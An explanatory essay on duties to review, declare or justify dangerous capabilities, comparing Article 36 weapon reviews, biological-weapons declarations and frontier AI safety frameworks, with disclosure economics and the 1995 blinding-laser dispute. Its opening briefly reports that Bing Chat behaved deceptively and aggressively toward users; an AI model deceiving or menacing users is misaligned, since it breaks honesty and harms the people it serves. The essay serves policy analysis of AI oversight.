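# Duties to explain the development of dangerous capabilities, and what happens when states and AI companies refuse

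## What a duty to explain is and how it could change behaviour

In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web. Users soon found that it could be deceptive and openly aggressive. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Microsoft never published a report on the episode, to the dismay of many AI researchers.

No law at the time required such a report. A duty to explain is a rule or promise that requires an actor developing a dangerous capability to review it, declare it or give reasons for thinking it safe. It does not itself forbid the capability. These actors are mostly states, which build weapons and study dangerous germs, and companies that build the most capable AI models.

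A duty to explain demands less of a developer than a ban, a licence or an inspection. By itself, it does not rule a capability out, let an authority withhold permission until the developer's answer satisfies it, or bring in people the developer does not control. Governments therefore accept it fairly readily, and sceptics doubt that it achieves much. Such duties are common. *The Proof is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2020) cites a count of 227 arms control agreements, of which about 85 had self-reporting as their most intrusive form of monitoring.

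### Three regimes and how they differ

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires each party to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (BWC) bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. Its parties have agreed to submit yearly declarations of their laboratories, biodefence work and disease outbreaks, known as confidence-building measures (CBMs). Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

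These regimes differ in whether they are legally binding. Article 36 is treaty law for the states that have ratified the protocol, while the CBMs rest on a political agreement. Safety frameworks began as company promises, and in January 2026 a California statute, SB 53, gave some of them legal backing. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force through tort law, the law of compensation for harm, because a court can consider them when deciding whether a developer took reasonable care. That helps only after harm has happened and somebody sues.

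They also differ in who receives the explanation. An Article 36 review can stay inside the defence ministry that wrote it, while CBMs go to other governments and safety frameworks go to the public. For outside reviews of AI developers, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a range from total confidentiality, where the public does not even learn that a review took place, to detailed public reporting. Developers may be more willing to let reviewers in if the review is confidential, but outsiders then learn the least.

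Some duties require facts and others require reasons. A state can give a complete and accurate list of its high-containment laboratories without telling its neighbours why it wants them. A legal review of a weapon, by contrast, has to reach a conclusion and support it. Facts are easier to check than reasons, but they reveal less about what the actor thinks it is doing.

The last difference is who checks. Verification means checking by someone the actor does not control, and none of the three regimes initially included it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, parties declare their stocks, an international organisation verifies the declarations on site, and any party may request a "challenge inspection" of another's facilities.

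### Five forms of refusal

Refusal means withholding the explanation that the duty calls for, and it takes five forms.

An actor under a duty to explain may stay silent, as the AI company xAI did when it missed its own 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework. It may give a partial answer. Section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act required companies to disclose each year whether their minerals came from mines controlled by armed groups in the Congo, and in the early reports companies typically wrote that they could not tell. It may give a false answer, as the Soviet Union did in declarations that left out a weapons programme. It may rewrite the duty, for instance by raising a danger threshold shortly before a new model would have crossed it. Or it may dispute that the duty applies. In 1950, when the UN was drafting its covenant on civil and political rights, the Soviet Union and its allies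 resisted any reporting procedure, arguing that the UN Charter bars intervention in a state's domestic affairs.

Some forms of non-compliance are easier to notice than others. A missing declaration is listed as late, but a convincing false one is recorded as full compliance, so a rising count of declarations is weak evidence of honesty.

A change in reporting, meaning more or better documents, is also weak evidence of a change in conduct. Conduct changes when the actor drops the capability, alters it, delays it or guards it better. The Congo minerals rule produced poor documents at first, yet Creamer and Simmons note that some companies began to investigate where their minerals came from, and that auditors learned to certify sources as conflict-free. Some advocates credited the rule with a decline in rebel mining, which would be a relevant change in conduct, but the decline could have other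 causes.

### How an explanation could change the thing explained

The simplest way a duty to explain could change behaviour is by making the actor think as it writes the explanation. A ministry that must submit a new weapon for legal review has to describe how the weapon injures people, and if the review happens early enough, the ministry can still change the design. Similarly, governments preparing human rights reports collect information they might not otherwise have gathered, and sometimes find gaps they had missed. Inside a company, a written commitment also gives safety staff something to quote when there is pressure to meet a launch date.

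A duty to explain could also change behaviour through reputation. International bodies can rarely punish a state that fails to report, so they depend on moral persuasion and peer pressure. Creamer and Simmons add "lie aversion", the reluctance of officials to put their names to something untrue. These pressures are weak when the explanation never leaves the ministry, because they depend on a reader whose opinion matters.

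Explanations also give outsiders something to check. When Ecuador reported to the UN's Committee against Torture in 2009, a local foundation for victims of violence sent in its own account of ill-treatment in detention. This account conflicted with the government's, and the committee's conclusions addressed the inconsistencies. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues for disclosure partly for the same reason. If developers describe how they use their models in-house, independent parties may spot breaches or weaknesses the developers have missed.

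Finally, a duty to explain can expose companies to punishment for lying, because it requires them to make specific statements. A company can't be prosecuted for deceiving the public about a test result it never mentioned, but if it publishes a false result, laws against fraud and misleading customers may apply. Legal punishment is a much stronger threat to companies than to states, for which the usual penalty is diplomatic embarrassment.

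Each of these routes can fail. If specific statements attract lawsuits, company lawyers will write vague ones, and a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" is nearly impossible to break. If a state or company must declare what it finds, it may prefer not to look, or may move the work somewhere the rule does not cover, such as a classified programme or a model that only its own staff use.

A duty to explain can also become an empty routine. Critics of UN reporting call this "regulatory ritualism", meaning that people follow the procedure faithfully but have lost sight of its purpose. In one extreme case, the UN's Economic and Social Council invited states in 1965 to report on human rights in a three-year cycle and sent the reports to a sub-commission, which generally did not read them.

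### Silence as bad news

Two economists argued in 1981 that people with something to disclose will disclose it unasked if their audience is suspicious enough, which would make many duties to explain unnecessary.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number, and the seller cannot lie. If the label is blank, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could truthfully have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a label of "at least six" means the box holds exactly six.

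*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) derives the result from a model of a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and can report or conceal any of them, but cannot misreport. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any missing data is unfavourable. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything that matters to the purchase.

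Suppose five developers of a dangerous technology each have a different risk level, from 1 (safest) to 5. The lower customers and regulators believe a developer's risk to be, the better they treat it. Each developer knows its own level and can prove it at no cost. If all five keep quiet, outsiders can only assume that each has the average level of 3.

| Developers still silent | Risk that outsiders read into silence | Who gains by speaking |
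|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4, 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | nobody |

Developers 1 and 2 look better than the average of 3 if they publish, so they do. The average of those still silent is then worse, which gives developer 3 a reason to publish, and then developer 4. Developer 5 may stay silent, but by then observers can infer its number.

Grossman argues that laws compelling disclosure add very little to laws against lying when statements cost nothing to make or check, since even a monopolist would then volunteer the truth. The case for a duty to explain therefore has to begin with statements that are costly to make or check.

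They fail first when nobody can check the statement. Grossman's example is a doctor who announces that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. If developer 5 can claim a risk of 1 without being detected, outsiders learn nothing from such a claim, and developer 1 cannot set itself apart. Outsiders then go back to assuming the average risk of 3. A duty to explain does not fix this on its own, because it makes every developer speak without making their statements informative.

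In Grossman's account, a seller who cannot prove that a car is well built can instead guarantee it against breakdown, which anyone can observe. The nearest counterpart for a dangerous technology would be a developer accepting liability for accidents. That liability would be worth something only if the developer could pay for the accident, and there is no obvious equivalent for a secret weapon.

The argument also fails when silence has innocent reasons. Milgrom's model assumes that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which Milgrom acknowledges is extreme. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides, for each of the five developers, whether secrecy rules forbid it to speak, and that outsiders can't tell which developers are forbidden. The silent group now includes some safe developers who had no choice. If developers 4 and 5 stay silent even when they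 are free to speak, the average risk of a silent developer is about 3.4. Developer 3, if free, still does slightly better by publishing, but developers 4 and 5 do better by staying silent. The unravelling therefore stops before the two most dangerous developers disclose their risk. A state with a classified programme can always give secrecy as its reason for silence, whether or not it has anything to hide.

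AI companies may have their own excuse for not warning the public, which is that a warning could speed up a rival's research. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verifiable evidence that its system is dangerous. A public warning lets defenders prepare, which the laboratory values at *b*, but the laboratory loses an amount that varies between 0 and *C* by issuing it. A rival also reads the warning as a sign of progress and, with probability *x*, speeds up its own research. This causes the laboratory a further loss *K*, which is larger for an advanced laboratory because it has a lead to lose. The share of laboratories that warn is (*b* − *Kx*)/*C*, so the advanced ones warn less often.

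Invented numbers show the size of the effect. Let *K* be 2 for advanced laboratories and 1 for the others, with *b* = 3 and *C* = 10. Half of the laboratories with dangerous findings are advanced, and the rival thinks speeding up is worthwhile if it sees at least a 40 percent chance that it faces an advanced laboratory. In equilibrium, 15 percent of advanced laboratories and 22.5 percent of the others issue a warning, and the rival speeds up after three quarters of warnings. If a government subsidises warnings and raises *b* to 4, those shares rise to 20 and 30 percent, and the rival speeds up after every warning. Exactly 40 percent of warnings come from advanced laboratories in both cases. An official who looked only at the warnings would therefore see more of them, just as reliable as before, and would miss that the rival speeds up more often. Ding finds that a confidential channel alongside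 the public one can reduce the rival's response to each public warning.

This argument is theoretical and depends on rivals reasoning as carefully as the model assumes. But it shows that a leading laboratory's silence does not necessarily mean its safety results are bad.

A smaller problem is that readers can absorb only so much. In a variant of Milgrom's sales game, the buyer can take in only a few facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer knows this and can infer that the unreported facts are no better than the weakest one reported, but learns nothing more about them. A long system card, the report that a company publishes with a new AI model, may affect its readers in much the same way.

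### What human rights reporting shows

The best evidence on whether self-reporting works comes from outside the security field, from the main UN human rights treaties. Under these treaties, a state reports every two to five years to a committee of independent experts. The committee questions a government delegation and publishes recommendations, which most commentators consider legally non-binding.

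Creamer and Simmons studied how such a process could lead to improvements. They read all the state reports under four treaties, on civil and political rights, discrimination against women, torture, and the rights of the child, up to 2011 for the torture treaty and 2014 for the others. They scored each report on its candour about shortcomings, its response to the committee's earlier comments, and whether it contained statistics about outcomes. They also used records of committee sessions with five Latin American countries, counts of the "shadow reports" that civil society groups submit as alternatives to the official ones, press coverage across Latin America, and citations by the European and Inter-American human rights courts.

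Reports became more candid and more responsive over time, though those on civil and political rights and on children's rights lost some of their gains in candour in later years. In 1990 fewer than one in ten reports on civil and political rights contained any figures, but that share rose steeply between about 1995 and 2005. Shadow reports multiplied. Newspapers covered the reviews most in the year they took place and continued to cover them the following year. The regional courts drew on the committees' conclusions in their judgments.

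Creamer and Simmons draw four mechanisms from this: officials absorb international norms, governments learn and build capacity, domestic groups mobilise, and courts develop the law. They say they offer no causal test of any of these mechanisms. They mostly measured changes in reporting, and they cannot say whether the statistics in the reports are accurate.

Creamer and Simmons base their claims about conduct on their own earlier statistical work. *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019) links reporting under the Convention against Torture to less pervasive torture, and a companion study links repeated reviews to less discrimination against women. They call the effects modest but clearly detectable. States that report start out no better at respecting rights than states that do not, which weakens the suspicion that only states with good records take part. By contrast, a study based on interviews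 in the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland concluded that officials were generally unwilling to learn much from the process.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to secret security programmes. The torture results are encouraging, since prisons and policing touch on national security and governments guard them closely. But the mechanisms depend on conditions that secret programmes may not meet. The reports are public, and experts question the government in person, then again a few years later. Prisoners, families and local lawyers know things that the government has left out, and newspapers and courts can use what they say.

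An Article 36 review that stays in the ministry offers none of these. CBMs reach other governments, but no expert committee questions the state that sent them, and few people besides its employees see what a weapons laboratory does. Even in human rights, states resisted most when security or core social values were at stake, and in the early decades the committees deferred to them most on those issues. Of the three regimes, the AI frameworks come closest to the human rights model, because companies publish them and journalists and researchers read them. Yet outsiders cannot test a model that a company keeps to itself, and companies replace their models within months, whereas the human rights effects built up over repeated reviews years apart.

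### Why cause is hard to establish

If a duty to explain works as its supporters hope, much of its effect goes unrecorded. An engineer who knows that the lawyers will object drops the idea before writing it up, and the files look the same as if the idea had never occurred to anyone. Only projects that get far enough to need a review leave a record, so the records probably understate what the duty prevents.

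Visible changes in behaviour are also ambiguous. A company may credit its safety process for postponing a model that was late anyway, and an army may say it abandoned a weapon because it was unlawful, when the weapon was also expensive and unreliable. The states and companies that accept a duty may be those that would have behaved well without one. Influence on others is even harder to trace. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic warned publicly that its unreleased model Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and its rival OpenAI soon expanded its own programme of restricted access for cybersecurity. Ding concludes that public records are not enough to determine whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

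The most persuasive evidence that a review changed behaviour would be a design or release plan from before it, a different plan from after it, and a document from the time that gives the review as the reason for the change. Companies seldom publish all three, and defence ministries tend to classify them.

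## Article 36: a duty to review new weapons with no duty to publish

Article 36 is the oldest of the three duties. It requires a party to Additional Protocol I that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether the protocol, or any other rule of international law that binds the state, would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

The sentence leaves open who decides, by what method, and whether anyone else learns the answer. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), from the International Committee of the Red Cross, sets out what a proper review should cover. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, summarises the procedures of seven European countries, New Zealand and the United States, based on each government's answers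 to a questionnaire.

### How a review works

The duty covers weapons a state buys as well as those it develops. The ICRC reads "new" to mean new to the state, so a forty-year-old rifle needs a review if an army is acquiring it for the first time. An existing weapon also needs a review if a modification alters its function, or if the state joins a treaty that might affect the weapon's legality.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews*, a short public paper from about 2016, Britain reviews a weapon at three points: the decision to fund a capability, the decision to buy a particular piece of equipment, and the finished equipment's entry into service. When troops need something urgently, the lawyers may give their advice orally and write it up afterwards.

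States disagree about what Article 36 covers. British lawyers also review gun sights, laser designators, data links and the software that processes target data. If they conclude that an item such as a new radio needs no review, they record that decision as a "non-review". Dutch reviewers look at any instrument meant to cause harm or damage, however slight. When Germany ratified the protocol, it declared that the new rules apply only to conventional weapons, which puts nuclear, chemical and biological weapons outside Article 36. Germany has none of these, but several other governments share its view, which would exempt a nuclear-armed state's most destructive weapons from review.

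Each of the four procedures below places the review inside the defence ministry.

| State | Who reviews | Effect of the finding | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Commission with six permanent members from the ministry, set up in 2002 | Advice to the Chief of Defence, not binding but usually followed | Officials who need to know, although the files are not classified |
| Germany | Steering group led by the ministry's lawyers, set up in 2015 | Legal assessment, binding unless overruled; the purchase is a separate decision | Case by case, under domestic law |
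| Netherlands | Advisory commission, set up in 1978 | The minister's decision, which binds the armed forces | Government employees who need to know |
| United Kingdom | Serving military lawyers at a ministry think tank | Legal advice that may record limits on use | No general access; reviews deal with classified material |

The British lawyers work outside the chains of command of the army, navy and air force, which gives them some distance from the officers who want the weapon, but they still work for the ministry that is buying it. None of the four procedures includes verification.

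The lawyers first look for a rule against the specific weapon. The ICRC's list of such rules runs from an 1868 declaration against small explosive projectiles to modern bans on poison, chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers. If no specific rule applies, they apply the general ones. The weapon must not cause unnecessary suffering or widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment, and its users must be able to direct it at a military target and limit its effects. For a weapon that no existing rule covers, the ICRC relies on the Martens clause, an old formula that appeals to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

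The reviewers consider only the weapon's normal or expected use, since soldiers can misuse almost anything. Whether that use is lawful often depends on where it takes place. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, which commanders might lawfully fire at a target in open country but not at the same target in a town. The ICRC advises reviewers to approve such a weapon with conditions, which the armed forces then write into their rules of engagement.

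Reviewers depend heavily on evidence from the people who make or want the weapon. A German project team must supply a full technical description, including the weapon's actual effects and reliability, an account of its effects on the natural environment and, where relevant, medical opinions. The Belgian commission always asks for the manufacturer's description. German reviewers may also request outside expertise, and the Belgians may run their own tests. For projectiles designed to hurt people without killing them, a Belgian military laboratory fired at stand-ins for the human body and modelled the impact numerically. Based on those studies, the commission recommended guidelines for users on safe firing distances. British lawyers ask for all relevant trial data, including live-firing results, and list what they received in footnotes to their advice. They send the draft to the procurement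 team to check their technical understanding, and a second lawyer must also sign the final version.

A Dutch review can end in approval, approval with conditions, or rejection. By 2017 the Dutch had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions. The conditions go into operating instructions or directives from the Chief of Defence and bind all the armed forces. German officials told SIPRI that legal grounds alone can decide only a few reviews, such as those of weapons under an absolute ban. Usually a review supplies criteria for the purchase or rules for using the weapon.

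The typical effect of a review is a limit on how soldiers may use a weapon, which changes their conduct if they observe it. Outright rejections are harder to find, partly because Dutch officials tell the requesting unit early if the answer is going to be no, and the unit can then withdraw the request or submit a different weapon. A count of formal Dutch rejections would therefore miss many of the cases in which the review had the most effect.

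### Why each state judges its own weapons

The diplomats who negotiated the protocol in Geneva in the 1970s discussed a proposal for a committee of 31 states that would consider restrictions on particular weapons, but the conference dropped it. Article 36 survived, but each state judges its own weapons, and no international body receives the reviews, compares them or questions their authors. Restrictions on particular weapons moved to a separate treaty, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

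One state's review does not settle whether another state can lawfully use a weapon. When Britain buys equipment that an ally already uses and has reviewed, it still does its own review, on the grounds that states have different legal obligations and interpret even shared ones differently.

Lawyers distinguish duties of conduct, which require a proper process, from duties of result, which require a particular outcome. Article 36 is a duty of conduct. A state that never reviews its weapons is in breach even if they are all lawful. If it reviews a weapon carefully but reaches the wrong conclusion, it has complied with the article, though it may break other rules when it uses the weapon. Article 36 also doesn't specify what a state must do when a review finds that a weapon is prohibited. The ban on using the weapon comes from the rule identified in the review.

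It is hard for outsiders to check whether a state complies with Article 36, because the evidence is a legal process inside a ministry, and the article does not require anyone to publish it. A ban on landmines is easier to check because outsiders can look for mines.

According to the ICRC's commentary on the protocol, quoted in the ICRC's 2006 guide, the article implies a duty to set up internal procedures for examining legality, and other parties "can ask to be informed on this point". This gives other governments a basis for asking how a state conducts its reviews, but it doesn't entitle them to see the review itself or give the public any right to information. The protocol also sets no deadline for a reply and assigns no one to follow up.

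### How many states comply

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol. The usual rough estimate is that fewer than 20 states are known to conduct reviews. In 2006 the ICRC wrote that only "a limited number" had mechanisms or procedures in place, and in 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen still wrote of "a very limited number". Neither work includes a full count.

Taken at face value, the estimate means that fewer than one party in eight reviews its weapons. The share of parties known to do so is lower still, because the 20 include states that are not parties to the protocol, such as the United States and Israel. The ICRC argues that the duty to review applies to every state anyway, since a state that may not use illegal weapons has to find out which ones are illegal. That argument is open to dispute, and some governments reject it. But a state can have practical reasons to review its weapons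 whether or not the treaty binds it. The British paper mentions that an early legal warning can stop the ministry wasting money on a weapon it could not use.

Membership of the protocol is therefore a poor guide to which states conduct reviews. Ukraine's delegation said at UN talks in September 2026 that some states outside the protocol have effective procedures while some parties have none, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

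The low count has at least two possible explanations. Most parties may not review their weapons, including the many that import them and may assume that the seller's lawyers have done so. Or some parties may conduct reviews without disclosing them. A defence ministry that keeps careful reviews secret is hard to distinguish from one that has never written any, because both can tell journalists that they take their obligations seriously and do not comment on classified programmes. The protocol does not require parties to give notice that a review has taken place, so there is no list of parties whose reviews are overdue.

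The estimate counts only "known" reviewers, so it measures which governments have been willing to describe a procedure. SIPRI's compendium contains only descriptions that governments supplied themselves. One of its stated aims was to let states show their commitment to the law, which appeals most to states that can demonstrate it. The estimate therefore probably understates the number of states that conduct reviews, and it does not measure how good those reviews are.

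Governments have become somewhat more willing to discuss how they review weapons. In 2015 Britain hosted what it called the first international forum on weapon reviews, with fourteen states as the main participants. Australia has since convened three expert meetings on reviewing autonomous weapons. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records that officials presented their national practices at the third meeting, in Geneva in March 2025. This change in reporting is useful to a ministry that wants to copy a working procedure.

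### Britain and the case for secrecy

Britain, for example, explains how it reviews weapons but not what it finds. Its paper describes which lawyers do the work, how long their postings last, when in the purchasing process they give advice and which documents they demand. The paper has enough detail for a reader to set up a similar office, but it does not mention how many reviews the lawyers complete in a year, how often they impose limits, or whether they have ever stopped a purchase.

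A member of the public can ask for a copy of a weapon review under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. But the act has exemptions for information that would harm defence and for confidential legal advice, and a review may fall under both. Neither exemption is absolute, so officials must weigh the public interest in disclosure.

Britain does not breach Article 36 by withholding its findings, because the article does not require states to publish them. The UK Ministry of Defence says it withholds them because reviews inherently deal with classified material about how weapons perform and how the armed forces use them. A review of a new missile might reveal its accuracy, its blast radius and the conditions in which it fails. The Netherlands restricts access to its reviews partly to protect manufacturers' secrets.

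Another argument against publication is that it could make reviews less candid. A lawyer who expects her advice to be published may write it defensively, and engineers may hand over fewer of the awkward test results. The British system depends on constant contact between the lawyers and the procurement team, and the Dutch system depends on an early private warning. Publication might weaken reviews at the stage when they are most likely to change a design.

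These are good reasons to withhold some documents, but not all of them. Belgium does not classify its reviews but limits access to officials who need to know, so military sensitivity cannot be the whole explanation. A ministry could publish its method, its conclusion on each weapon, or a summary of its reasons, and each option would have different drawbacks for it.

Publishing the review method carries very little risk, as the nine countries in the compendium showed. Publishing conclusions is riskier, because an enemy that learns a weapon is approved only for open country has one more reason to hide in towns. But conditions that already appear in operating instructions are widely read within the armed forces, and the general rules against indiscriminate attacks are public.

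A summary of reasons would probably be the most useful of the three. British reviewers already put the documents they rely on in footnotes, so they could presumably set out the legal reasoning without attaching the test data. Any ministry could announce that a weapon is lawful, but outsiders can check specific reasons. If a ministry wrote that a bullet does not expand in the body in normal use, surgeons treating the wounded could eventually contradict it. Such checks are easier for weapons than for most secret technologies, because people outside the ministry see the effects once an army uses them.

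### Autonomous weapons

Since 2024 governments have had a chance to write a more explicit review duty for autonomous weapon systems, which can identify, select and attack a target without a human operator intervening. These systems are hard to review legally because their behaviour depends on software, data and surroundings, and an update can change what the lawyers approved. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave a group of governmental experts until 2026 to settle on elements of a possible agreement.

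The group's draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), listed legal reviews among the things that states "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations". Under the draft, states should review an autonomous weapon before deployment, and again after any modification that significantly affects how it finds and attacks targets or its expected effects. The draft encouraged states to exchange practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial confidentiality. It would not have required any state to tell another what a review had found.

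In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the talks in March, Stop Killer Robots called the word "should" a step backwards, because reviews are already a legal obligation under Article 36. The campaign wanted the whole list to become binding and the word "significant" removed, so that fewer modifications would escape review. It also doubted the evidence that reviewers would have to use, arguing that realistic simulations give some indication of how simple, predictable systems will behave but are not a reliable test of more complex ones.

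By September the draft paragraph used the word "must" and tied it to each state's existing obligations under international law. A Utrecht University delegation, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, welcomed this, arguing that most states have a legal duty to conduct reviews. Ukraine hoped the paragraph would help develop an emerging international standard. Britain supported including reviews but saw particular value in the provision's voluntary exchange of practice, which it thought could build confidence in the standards states apply.

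On the last day of the talks, Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, gave its own reading of the new verb. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, Türkiye said that "must" restates existing obligations and applies to each state only as far as that state already has them. On this reading, a state with no duty to review its weapons would not acquire one from the text. Türkiye added that nothing in the report should require states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data.

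The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the *European Journal of International Law*'s blog EJIL: Talk!, that the report's description of an autonomous weapon could widen Article 36 in a way that governments may not have intended. Earlier drafts covered components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, while the adopted version covers weapons and components "operating together" that can find and attack a target.

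In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a separate program may confirm it, and any of several launchers may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next. Sari suggests that equipment that is not a weapon might then need a mandatory review simply because it could feed such a system. The group's chair maintained that the new phrase meant the same as the old one. The wider reading would change less for British reviewers, who already examine data links and targeting software, than for a ministry that reviews only munitions. But even British reviewers can't easily review a combination that nobody has chosen in advance.

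Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress states had made, but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. In the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. It still wanted the conference to authorise negotiations, and warned that another round of discussion would not resolve what the experts had left open. Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

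The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and did not authorise treaty negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. The treaty's 128 parties will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the agreement does not settle whether any future measures would be legally binding.

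This changes little for parties to Additional Protocol I, which must already review every autonomous weapon they build or buy. States outside the protocol, including the United States, Israel and Türkiye, have no new treaty obligation to conduct such reviews.

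## Blinding lasers and exploding bullets: two weapon reviews argued over in public

Outsiders seldom read weapon reviews, so they can rarely tell whether a review changed a weapon. In two disputes of the 1990s, though, the legal arguments for a weapon became public and opponents attacked them. The weapons were lasers that could blind soldiers and a Norwegian bullet with an explosive filling. The United States, which reviews new weapons under a Pentagon instruction rather than Article 36, defended both. W. Hays Parks, an Army lawyer, worked on both disputes.

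### The Army's case for blinding lasers

On 29 September 1988 the US Army's most senior lawyer, Hugh Overholt, signed a memorandum that Parks had prepared. The Army printed it in its legal journal that November, and the ICRC later reprinted it as *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988). In it, Parks answered the underlying question of whether an army may use a laser to blind enemy soldiers on purpose, rather than reviewing a particular weapon.

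No rule banned lasers by name, so Parks applied the general ban on weapons "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering", a wording that dates from 1907. He compared the laser with shell fragments, bullets, mines and flying debris, which had blinded Americans in both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. Because these often kill as well, he concluded that a laser was more humane. He also argued that since the law allows a soldier to kill an enemy, it cannot require that wounds heal by the end of the war.

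Parks's sharpest argument was that a ban would be inconsistent. Everyone accepted that a gunner could aim a laser rangefinder at a tank and incidentally blind a soldier riding on it, but under a ban, Parks wrote, the same gunner could not point a laser at a soldier walking ten metres away. He also treated Sweden's failed attempts to win a ban as evidence that blinding was lawful, reasoning that nobody would need a new rule against something already illegal.

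Some of this reasoning is weak. Fragments blind a few of the people they hit, whereas blindness is the expected injury from a laser aimed at the eyes. A test that compares each weapon with those already in use will also approve almost anything no worse than the worst of them. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, Doswald-Beck (1996), who was deputy head of the ICRC's legal division, offers a more ordinary explanation for Sweden's failure. She recalls that most governments in 1986 thought such weapons were science fiction.

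In 1994 Army lawyers reviewed the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a weapon that mounts on an M16 rifle. They concluded that even a ban on lasers meant solely to blind would not cover it, because its main effect was to disrupt enemy optical equipment and its effect on people was "ancillary". Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) disputes this distinction, arguing that if the LCMS were fired at someone looking through binoculars, it would leave the binoculars intact and their lenses would concentrate the beam on the most sensitive part of the eye.

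### The order of events in 1995

The ICRC had been working on the issue since 1986. It held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991, sent the findings to every government, and in 1994 published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. By then governments were preparing a conference to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and the conference could add a new protocol to the convention if no state objected.

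| Date in 1995 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | 25 states support a protocol on blinding lasers; only the United States declares itself opposed |
| May | Human Rights Watch publishes details of ten US laser weapon programmes |
| June | The Army decides to buy the LCMS while the Pentagon reviews its laser policy |
| 31 July | 51 members of Congress write to Defense Secretary William Perry in support of a ban |
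| 31 August | The Army awards the LCMS production contract |
| 1 September | Perry prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently and backs negotiations |
| 25 September | The review conference opens in Vienna |
| 5 October | Negotiators settle the protocol's wording; Deputy Secretary John White orders the Army to stop the LCMS |
| 12 October | The Pentagon announces the cancellation |
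| 13 October | The conference adopts the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons |

Legal review did not stop the LCMS. The Pentagon cancelled it even though its lawyers had approved it and still considered it lawful. *Army Halts Work on Lasers That Blind* (Associated Press, in the Roanoke Times, 1995) quotes the Army's vice chief of staff, who obeyed White's order but insisted that the programme was "fully consistent" with Pentagon policy and the law of war. *Don't hinder development of laser countermeasures*, a letter in Military & Aerospace Electronics replying to a March 1997 article, still gave the 1988 opinion as the American position.

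The protocol did not stop it either, because White's order came eight days before the conference adopted the text, and the protocol entered into force only in July 1998. Some of the influence ran the other way, since the negotiators took the core of their definition, "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", from Perry's statement.

The negotiations may still have influenced White's decision to stop the LCMS. For five weeks after Perry's announcement the Army maintained that the programme was unaffected, and Human Rights Watch suspected that the Pentagon had worded the policy to spare its existing programmes. In Vienna the delegates disagreed about the word "specifically". France took it to mean "exclusively", while the Americans said it also covered a laser for which blinding was only one purpose. At the ICRC's urging, the delegates wrote the American reading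 into the text, so the ban covers lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". This weakened the defence the Army's lawyers had prepared in 1994 against a ban on lasers designed *solely* to blind. The delegates accepted the new wording on the day White stopped the programme. The timing suggests a connection, but White cited only "a variety of reasons" in the letter to the Army.

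At the Pentagon's briefing, officials gave as reasons that the LCMS did not fit the new policy and that the United States had a chance to stop a dangerous weapon from spreading. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*, the Pentagon's spokesman also said that the weapon was of little real value and that its backpack was so heavy that the soldier could have carried nothing else. The Army had spent $23 million on the LCMS. Human Rights Watch had reported that the United States had spent perhaps $400 million on such lasers without fully fielding one. Another blinding laser, the Dazer, was shelved in the same weeks, but a military spokesman told the Roanoke Times that the decision predated Perry's announcement and was not a direct result of it.

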